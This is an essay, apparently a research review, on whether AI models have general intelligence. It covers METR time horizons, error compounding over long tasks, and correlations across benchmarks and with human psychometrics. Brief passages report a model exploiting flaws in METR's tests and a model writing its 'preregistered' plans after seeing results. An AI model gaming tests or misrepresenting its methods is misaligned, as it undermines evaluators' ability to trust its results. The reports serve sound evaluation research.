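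The model's performance was similarly uneven when Mollick asked it for original research. It chose a question about the fees for registering a company, found suitable data from Colorado and the United Kingdom, and designed a study that he considers better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism of its drafts from other AI agents with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also told it to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to the hypothesis and methods beforehand. It kept its plans inside the project instead, and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

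This is one experienced user's impression of tasks he picked himself, and he says no human has fully checked the research. But Anthropic's own testing is consistent with his impression. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the company's safety report, quotes the report as finding "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards. In exercises with scientific teams, the model cited only superficially relevant literature and overestimated how new a minor variation was.

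Such gaps are harder to interpret than a model misreading a clock. They might reflect thin coverage in training, since no automatic check can measure whether a course is a joy to take. They might equally come from lacking a general ability to judge what matters, which would explain a paper that keeps every analysis. It is also hard here to separate a misread request from poor reasoning. Mollick couldn't always tell whether he was seeing a weakness of the model, a difference in taste, or his own failure to say what he wanted.

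## Performance on tasks that last hours or days

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. If an agent can complete an eight-hour task, it isn't obvious why it should fail at a sixteen-hour one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asks whether the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row. The agent might lack an ability that only long tasks require, such as keeping track of a plan or learning from what it has already tried. Or it might make small errors at the same rate throughout, so a longer task gives it more chances to go wrong.

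### METR's time horizon

Much of the evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the agents' results:

*S*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*]

Here *S* is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task,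 because many workers could divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

METR's estimates rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and METR can't find a model's limit without tasks that the model fails. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

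A month later, METR (2026) considered none of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, because the model had often exploited flaws in the tests. Counting those attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40), discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. This account is third-hand, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

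Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, an early-2026 model at the edge of what METR could then measure, had an 80% horizon of about four hours.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's own tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields too, estimating horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software. In early 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating websites and desktop programs.

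Those computer tasks are not hard for people. Epoch AI reports that on OSWorld, one of the benchmarks METR used, people took a median of 112 seconds and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best systems at the time scored a little over 40%. Yet similar systems could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. OSWorld's designers traced 75% of the failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so many of them resemble a model's trouble with clock hands. METR doubts that inaccurate clicking explains the equally short horizons on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure instead of its image.

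The horizons for mathematics and programming doubled every two to six months. Those for computer use lagged by about two years but grew at a similar rate, while those for self-driving took about 20 months to double. If one core served every domain, improving it should lengthen all the horizons, and most of them did lengthen together. But developers were adding computing power and training data in all these areas, so separate skills could have produced the same trend. METR also had little data on the kinds of work that AI does worst.

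Video questions were an exception, since length had little effect on accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add many reasoning steps, because the question stays about the same length. If so, models struggle with long tasks because many steps have to go right, and duration alone has little effect.

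### Small errors over many steps

Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and that a single error ruins the whole task. If errors are independent, the agent succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. The length at which it succeeds half the time is then:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

This gives 69 steps for an agent that is right 99% of the time and 693 steps for one that is right 99.9% of the time. On a test of single steps, the second agent would score less than one percentage point higher. On a 300-step task, it would succeed 74% of the time and the first agent 5%. Someone who saw only the results on the long task could easily think the second agent had a new ability. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same calculation to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is.

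Ord applied this idea to METR's data, assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person. Each agent then has a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. His curve fitted about as well as METR's and had one fewer adjustable parameter.

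People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. A constant failure rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI models at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the human curve might only look different because it combines people of different ability.

Ord's model doesn't entirely remove the need to explain failures by a missing faculty, because it assumes that an agent cannot recover from an error. Most real work allows some recovery, and noticing errors seems like a fairly general ability. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons partly to greater reliability and partly to better adaptation to mistakes, so models seem to have been gradually acquiring some of this ability.

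Failures are also less random than the simplest version of the model implies. In repeated runs, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. If it had an even chance on every such task, six attempts at the same task would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶).

A defender of the constant-error model can reply that some tasks have harder steps than others. With 100 steps, 99.9% accuracy per step gives a 90% chance of success, while 97% gives only 5%. This reply keeps the model's arithmetic, but an agent's success then depends heavily on the task, even among tasks that take people the same time. So the model can explain why success falls with length, but something else has to explain why performance is uneven between tasks.

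### Whether agents become more reliable during a task

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change:

*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/*λ*)^*κ*]

The number *λ* sets the overall timescale. If *κ* is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If *κ* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that survives the beginning becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, with the strongest models between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. The formula gives these predictions:

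| *κ* | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 32% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 5% | 31% |

Because of Hamilton's results, Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), but he concluded that an important difference between people and agents remained. If people with the same 50% horizon as an agent do better on very long tasks, they may have some way of keeping a project on course that agents lack. Hamilton was more cautious, because the data were limited and METR's original curve fitted about as well.

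Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, raises a more basic objection. METR's curve compares different tasks of different lengths, so it can't show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a single task. Suppose an agent is right on 99.9% of steps in half of all tasks and 98% of steps in the other half. Its average success is 66% at 50 steps and 30% at 500. A single constant rate that gave 66% at 50 steps would give only 1.5% at 500, so the agent seems to become more reliable as it works, even though its reliability never changes within any task. This happens because at 500 steps it fails nearly all the harder tasks, and its successes come from the easier ones.

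Zhao then used repeated runs of the same tasks to fill in some of the missing information. None of the main analyses showed a falling failure rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the analyses suggested that the rate rises during a task, but in the newer data this result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The analyses also need assumptions that can't be tested with this data, and the apparent rise might only mean that difficulty for a model grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao's objection to the earlier conclusion is stronger than the evidence for a rising rate, because it follows from the mathematics alone. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to watch agents do the same task at several lengths.

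### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues ran that kind of experiment. They gave models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (which word to look up next), so the model only had to execute the steps.

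All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best of the group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with constant accuracy would have to be wrong on nearly 5% of turns to do that badly. Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate.

Sinha and colleagues suspected that errors were causing further errors, so they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse a model did at turn 100. Even several very large models that were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct record did worse when it contained errors. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from pretraining, because the likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is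 another mistake.

This resembles an inability to notice and disregard one's own errors, but not every model showed it. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, and were trained with reinforcement learning, stayed about as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have shifted them from continuing the text towards getting the task right. But these models' input also left out their reasoning from earlier turns, and removing earlier history helped ordinary models too. The improvement may therefore come as much from the text the models were given as from any new ability.

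The researchers also asked for many additions in a single turn and measured the longest list each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Even very large models could do only a few additions without written reasoning, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, Gemini would make about one error in 540 steps and GPT-5 about one in 10,000. Both would look almost perfect on a test of one addition, so the 18-fold difference in length need not reflect a different kind of ability.

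These results fit the coverage explanation fairly well, because a change in training removed a weakness that larger models still had. Someone who favours the many-tools picture can say that training added another tool, for ignoring earlier mistakes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it provides little evidence about planning, because the models never had to choose what to do next. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, including online shopping, but in real tasks an agent can also change its plan or undo a mistake.

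### Work without a clear right answer

METR's time-horizon tasks mostly have answers that a program can check. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too unrealistic to show much about AI's effect on work. He quotes METR's admissions that they involve no other agents, rarely require economical use of a limited resource, and seldom penalize a single mistake. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs checks.

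METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Accumulated slips are a poor explanation for these failures, because scoring an argument doesn't take hundreds of steps. The coverage explanation fits them better, since reinforcement learning is hard to apply where nobody can quickly check the answer. But a model with a general core should be able to apply what it learned on checkable tasks to these tasks too, so the failures also give some support to the missing-core view.

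Data from AI companies suggest that ordinary work is harder for agents than benchmarks imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Projections from benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

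The comparison exaggerates the difference because METR times people who are new to the material. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert could be up to ten times faster, which would make the same task count as ten times shorter. Allowing for that leaves a gap of about three to four times. The benchmark figure in his comparison is also extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured directly on METR's tasks.

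### Memory and continual learning

Another possible explanation for models' weakness on long projects is that they lack lasting memory and continual learning (learning that goes on after training ends). A new employee remembers last month's decisions and gets better at the job, whereas a language model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed after release, so it keeps what it learns on a job only while that information remains in the text it can read. On this account, models' reasoning may still be as general as anyone's. A person who could form no new memories would also struggle to run a business for a year, but this wouldn't show that they couldn't reason.

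This explanation works better for company projects than for METR's tasks. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and gives people and agents the same instructions, so an agent seldom fails one because it has forgotten an earlier meeting. In the dictionary experiment, the models had access to the whole record, and removing it sometimes improved their performance. A better way of using the record would have helped them more than a longer record.

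Developers can give a model some memory through its harness, the software that provides its tools and manages what it reads. For example, a file of notes can preserve facts and decisions. But notes may not be able to replace the learning that turns a new employee into an expert, because much of what an expert knows never gets written down.

Calling continual learning a missing part also doesn't rule out that models lack a core. Byrnes's core is itself a learning algorithm, so he could say that models that can't learn on the job lack exactly what makes people generally intelligent. Mineault and colleagues would instead blame gaps in the training data. On the many-tools picture, memory and learning are just more tools, though unusually valuable because they help build the rest.

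A fair test would give agents and new employees the same project for several months, with the same documents and equally good note-taking systems. If the agents improved as quickly as the employees, this would suggest that a lack of stored information had been holding them back. If they took good notes but kept making a beginner's mistakes, the explanation would have to lie in how they learn or reason.

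## How strongly a model's scores on different tests go together

The best statistical argument that AI models have some general ability comes from comparing many of them on many tests. A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at programming, law and reading comprehension too. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people and proposed a single general intelligence to explain it.

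### Correlation and principal component analysis

Imagine a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. To compare two columns, a researcher converts the scores to z-scores, this time using the average and spread of the models themselves, and then averages the products of each model's pair:

*r* = (1/*N*) Σ *uᵢvᵢ*

Here *uᵢ* and *vᵢ* are model *i*'s z-scores on the two tests, and *N* is the number of models. The correlation, *r*, is 1 if the scores rise together along a straight line, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one set falls along a straight line as the other rises. A rank correlation uses each model's rank on each test instead of its score.

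A correlation matrix is a grid of the correlations between every pair of tests. Twelve tests make 66 pairs, so researchers often condense the grid with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of z-scores that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise the variation could always be increased by using larger weights. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.

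If *K* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component weights them equally and accounts for this share of the total variance (the square of the standard deviation):

[1 + (*K* − 1)*r*] / *K*

If every pair of tests has a correlation (*r*) of 0.5, the first principal component explains 54% of the variance in scores with twelve tests and 62.5% with four. Even with four unrelated tests, it would explain 25%. Percentages from studies with different numbers of tests are therefore hard to compare.

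When the first component is large and all its weights are positive, a single overall ranking of the models predicts most of their scores fairly well. This is a general factor in the statistical sense, but it doesn't show what produced the ranking.

### General factors in language models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac used scores from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models and had 591 after removing near copies. Most were small by today's standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

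Every pair of their 12 tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73. The usual figure for people is 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. (They used factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis that separates what the tests share from what is peculiar to each.)

Ilić and Gignac's tests were rather alike, however. Nine of the 12 came from one benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects, and none measured spatial ability. Three of the knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, so they were practically the same test. A single factor alone also fitted the data poorly, so they had to add a smaller factor for knowledge and reading and allow for extra similarity between three pairs of tests. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement,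 meaning accumulated expertise.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has since compared a more varied set of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. If models had separate skills for mathematics and coding, one might expect scores on two mathematics tests to correlate much more strongly with each other than with scores on a coding test. The small difference between 0.79 and 0.68 is probably the strongest evidence for generality in these data.

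Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, though. With five models, two unrelated tests would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time by chance. Chance can't explain such a high median across so many pairs, but it makes individual entries in the grid unreliable.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the strongest factor. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The component's weights on the five tests were almost equal, so by the formula above the tests must have correlated at about 0.87 on average.

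Other researchers have found several factors instead of one. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran 60 models on 44 tasks. They extracted eight factors and labelled them as skills such as understanding long documents, following instructions and graduate-level reasoning. Some tasks that look alike fell under different factors. For example, TriviaQA and GPQA are both question-answering tests, but TriviaQA fell under the long-document factor and GPQA under graduate-level reasoning.

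This conflicts with the other results less than it seems. Factor analysis finds a few dimensions that capture most of the variation in scores, but researchers can rotate the axes without changing the fit. They can therefore describe the same scores as one large general factor with small remaining factors, or as several skills that divide the general part among them. Maimon and colleagues also assumed from the start that the skills were uncorrelated, and they say that eight isn't the only correct number of skills. The number of factors is partly a choice about how to describe the data.

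### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the agreement between benchmarks to give each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model *m* has a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the predicted score is:

score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / [1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))]

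A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 27% and GPT-5 would score 73%. Because the formula is fitted to all the models and benchmarks together, two models that never took the same test can be compared, as long as other models link their tests.

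Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average, which is good for a formula with only one number per model. They say that a single number can't fully represent a model's abilities, and that they chose it for simplicity.

Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that the two companies had concentrated on different things.

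Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar. The second was only just larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights for operating computers and doing office work, and negative weights for some visual tests and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and GPT-5 was at the other end.

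The figure of one half is a rough estimate. Most models had taken only some of the benchmarks, so the analysis filled in missing scores from the five most similar cases. This probably makes the benchmarks agree somewhat more than they would with complete data.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two imaginary worlds that would both produce a large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only increase that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. They improve them all because customers want models that can do many things.

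The deep world is close to the core picture. The contingent world resembles the many-tools picture, but the missing-core view also predicts it for today's models.

Suppose a company releases a new model every year, and each scores ten points higher than the last on both programming and law tests. A single improvement may have raised both scores (a deep correlation), or one team may have collected programming tasks while another hired lawyers to write examples (a contingent one). The scores would be the same either way, so analyzing them can't show which happened.

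AI's history has examples of both. AlphaGo was better than any human at Go but could do nothing else, as one would expect in a contingent world. Language models trained on fairly unselected web text later overtook specialised programs at many language tasks, which looks more like a deep world.

Epoch's writer took the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic programming, and its models became excellent at it without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. The writer thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training material was stronger evidence, though companies might spend the money even if training on one skill carried over well to others.

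The Claude component counts against the deep world as Epoch defines it, because in that world a developer couldn't improve one area alone. But hardly anyone who believes in a core would claim that developers can't do this. The coverage explanation predicts that a company that trains heavily on programming will get a model that is unusually strong at programming. It also predicts roughly what we see, a large first component and a small second one that reflects the company's priorities.

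### Trends that raise every score

Steady progress by itself can make unrelated skills correlate. Write a model's scores on two tests as *T* + *a* and *T* + *b*, where *T* is the part that rises with the release date and *a* and *b* are unconnected differences in the two skills. If the shared trend has nine times the variance of either remainder, the correlation is:

*r* = Var(*T*) / [Var(*T*) + Var(*a*)] = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

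The first principal component of the two tests would then account for 95% of the variance, even though a model that was unusually good at one skill for its release date would be no more likely to be unusually good at the second. Similarly, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies correlate because both increase with age.

Real benchmark data can have this problem. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task. For instance, METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and any sensible test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

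Krakauer tried to remove the trend over time. For each test, he fitted a straight line through the scores by release date and kept only each model's distance from the line. Models that were unusually good for their date on one test were usually also unusually good on the others. All ten correlations between his five tests remained positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, down from 90%. Release date therefore explains some of the agreement between tests, but apparently not most of it.

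Models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size and cost. Companies often sell a large model alongside a small, cheap one, and the large one is better at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, therefore examined size (the number of adjustable values in the network) in a large sample of models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size predicted.

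Kearns also found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, but adjusting for model size produced two factors, which accounted for 41% and 36%. The adjusted analysis also rescaled the scores to allow for flattening near the top and bottom. Rescaling without adjusting for size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor. This is another reason not to read much into how many factors a study finds.

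These adjustments can also remove too much. If models have a core that improves each year and with size, then subtracting the effects of date and size subtracts some of the core's influence. A larger network might equally well have room for more separate tools. The correlations that remain show that the agreement between tests isn't due only to date or size, but they can't show whether one ability or many produced it.

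### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer divided the models into four periods and analysed the same four tests in each. He argues that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024 and has since weakened, as companies moved from simply building bigger models to designing more specialised ones.

| Period | Models | Share of variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
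| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Models that reason at length before answering arrived in the last period. If they caused the first component to fall from 92% to 64%, that would suggest that developers can now raise some abilities without raising others, as in a contingent world.

Four models are too few to establish this. Krakauer tested his other results by shuffling the scores on each test to remove any real connection between tests. With seven models and four tests, the shuffled data still gave a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. Krakauer acknowledges that he can only describe the last period, not test it.

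The earlier drop is better supported, since it comes from comparing eight models with seven, and Krakauer points out that a few months is too short for much of a time trend. But correlations also fall when models become more alike. In the example with the shared trend, let *T* stand for a real general ability with a variance of 9, and suppose that its standard deviation is half as large among the models in a later period. Its variance is then 2.25, and the correlation falls from 0.9 to 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. For four such tests, the first component would fall from about 92% to 77%, even though the ability affects scores as much as before. Something like this may have happened, because average scores on Krakauer's tests rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left the best models less room to score above the others.

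Krakauer also reports that, once the general factor is removed, the tests mostly correlate negatively, with an average correlation of −0.24. The negative average comes from the way the factor is removed. When a first component has equal weights, removing it amounts to subtracting each model's own average from its scores. The five remainders must then add up to zero, so if one is above zero, at least one other must be below it. If the remainders are equally variable, this alone gives an average correlation of −1/4. Krakauer instead interprets the negative correlations as a trade-off in which a model gains one ability partly at the expense of another.

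The exceptions are more informative than the average. Scores in contest mathematics still correlated with scores in graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. These may be real groups of related skills, but the second component was never larger than shuffled data would produce in the analyses that Krakauer could test.

### A test with an unusual benchmark

To tell the deep world from the contingent one, Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into the training data, then checking whether scores on it follow the general ranking. In a deep world they should, because the ability behind that ranking would also help with the new task. In a contingent world nobody would have worked on improving that skill, so the best models overall would have no special advantage.

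It's hard to tell which tests are unusual for a model, since companies don't publish everything they train on. A benchmark also tends to attract attention when the top models do badly on it, so the well-known unusual tests aren't a fair sample.

Nobody seems to have reported a deliberate attempt to predict models' scores on a new kind of test from their scores on existing ones. Kearns did something related by leaving out one of the 19 tasks at a time and predicting the best models' scores on it from their results on the rest. But the tasks all came from the same public collection, so this shows how well abilities carry over to familiar kinds of question. ClockBench, which uses newly made clocks, is closer to a new kind of test, and the two versions of GPT-5 finished in an unexpected order on it. But it is a single test, chosen to be hard for models.

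A convincing test would need models of similar age and size, and several new tasks chosen before anyone knew how models would do on them. If the models differed in age and size, the newest and largest would probably do best because they read better or make fewer careless mistakes, and the result would again be consistent with there being a single core of general intelligence or not.

### Adding people to the data

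All these studies compare AI models only with each other. A statistical model published in September 2026 also includes nine groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts, and extends the Epoch Capabilities Index from one scale to four.

A single scale can't fit both people and AI models. Under the index's formula, whoever has the higher capability should score higher on every benchmark. But science and engineering graduates score about 98% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, while highly educated people working outside their own field get 22% on the hardest graduate-level science questions in GPQA, less than they would get by guessing. Many models have done worse than people on the puzzles but better on the science questions. If the index ranks people above such a model because of their puzzle scores, its formula implies that they should also score higher on the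 science questions.

The new version gives each test-taker four abilities *θ₁* to *θ₄* and each benchmark four positive weights *w₁* to *w₄*. The predicted score depends on the weighted sum of the abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty:

*w₁θ₁* + *w₂θ₂* + *w₃θ₃* + *w₄θ₄* − *D*

An S-shaped curve turns this into a score between the level of random guessing and 100%. Strength in one ability can therefore make up for weakness in another. The builders named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

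| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | Visual and abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Graduate science, advanced mathematics | Above every group of people |
| Agentic Capabilities | Long programming and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody ran these tests on the newest models |

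The builders checked how well each version predicted scores it had not seen by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it had given to the actual results. The version with four axes beat the version with one by about 1,000 units, with a standard error of 33, and beat the version with three by 191. This is overwhelming evidence against a single scale for this mixture of people and models, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from including people and how much from differences among the models.

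The four axes are much less certain. The table of test-takers and benchmarks is only 6% full, with about six scores for the average test-taker, and many arrangements of abilities and weights fit so few scores equally well. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis ended in two different sets of axes. The builders therefore required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at every ability, and committees at least as good as their members. They also treated each new model in a family as likely, but not certain, to be better than the one before. All ten runs then agreed on the axes, but four placed the human groups differently from the rest, and in those four, average adults ranked above the best models on the puzzle axis.

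The assumptions also make the four abilities rise together. If experts must be at least as good as generalists at everything, the analysis assumes some general superiority among people before any scores are included. It can show that one scale is not enough, but it can't measure how strongly the four abilities go together.

People and models could each still have a general factor even though a single scale doesn't fit both. Suppose three people score 80, 90 and 100 on puzzles and 20, 30 and 40 on science, while three models score 20, 30 and 40 on puzzles and 60, 70 and 80 on science. The correlation is 1 within each group but −0.79 for all six together, because the people are better at puzzles and the models at science. The correlation within each group could come from a core of its own, or just from a shared history of learning some things before others.

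### A profile that different systems share

A single number can rank models well, however uneven their performance, if they all have much the same strengths and weaknesses. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in six systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI.

The researchers had two AI models rate 19,535 existing test questions for how much each one demands of abilities such as memory, language and planning, on a scale from 0 to 5. They then used each system's right and wrong answers to estimate how great a demand it could meet. They merged abilities that the same questions tended to require, leaving eight.

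On a logarithmic scale, the six systems averaged 5.6 for general knowledge and about 4 for both language and social understanding. They averaged only 2.0 for planning and simulating actions, and 0.3 for object permanence, which means keeping track of things that are out of sight. Scores varied much more between abilities than between systems, even though the systems came from two different companies.

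Correlations don't reveal a weakness that all models share. If every model scored 30 points lower on a clock-reading test, the average would also drop by 30 points, so each model's z-score would stay the same. The correlation matrix and the general factor wouldn't change. Models can therefore have very uneven abilities compared with people and still have a stronger general factor among themselves than people do.

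The models' shared pattern of strengths and weaknesses is consistent with all three explanations of uneven performance, because Google and OpenAI use similar network designs, train on much of the same public text, and reward progress in many of the same areas.

Some of the shape may also come from the measuring scale. Prunty and colleagues warn that a demand of 4 on one ability isn't equivalent to a 4 on another. If the raters were stricter about planning than about knowledge, planning questions with modest demands would count as hard, and all six systems would look better at planning. The estimates of the systems' overall levels also assume that one baseline applies to all of them. When the researchers simulated systems with known abilities and gave each its own baseline, they could still recover the shapes well, but could hardly recover the levels at all.

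The newer systems' gains over the older ones were also uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning, while the next best system scored 2.37. Scores on knowledge and language differed relatively little between systems. An improvement confined to planning and control would be hard to explain in the deep world, where all scores should rise together. But the language questions were mostly easy, with 97% of them rated 1 or 2, so a stronger system had little room to show an advantage. Harder language questions would help show whether Gemini's gains were really concentrated in planning and control.

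## What human psychology says about a general factor

People are the standard example of a general intelligence, and their test scores produce a general factor much as AI models' scores do. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about what causes it, but they have found several ways it can arise without a single core. They have also studied people whose abilities are far more uneven than usual, which helps show how much we can infer from unevenness.

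### Spearman's general factor

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared schoolchildren's results in subjects such as classics with simpler measures, including how well they could tell musical pitches apart. Children who did well on one measure tended to do well on the others. He concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or groups of functions)" (quoted in *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors*), which allows for more than one function. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, Spearman thought the general factor reflected "mental energy", though he had difficulty defining exactly what it measured.

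Psychologists now call this factor *g*. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) reports that it typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests, so one person's scores can still vary widely from test to test. If two tests correlate at 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, about one in eight people who score two standard deviations above average on one test will score below average on the other.

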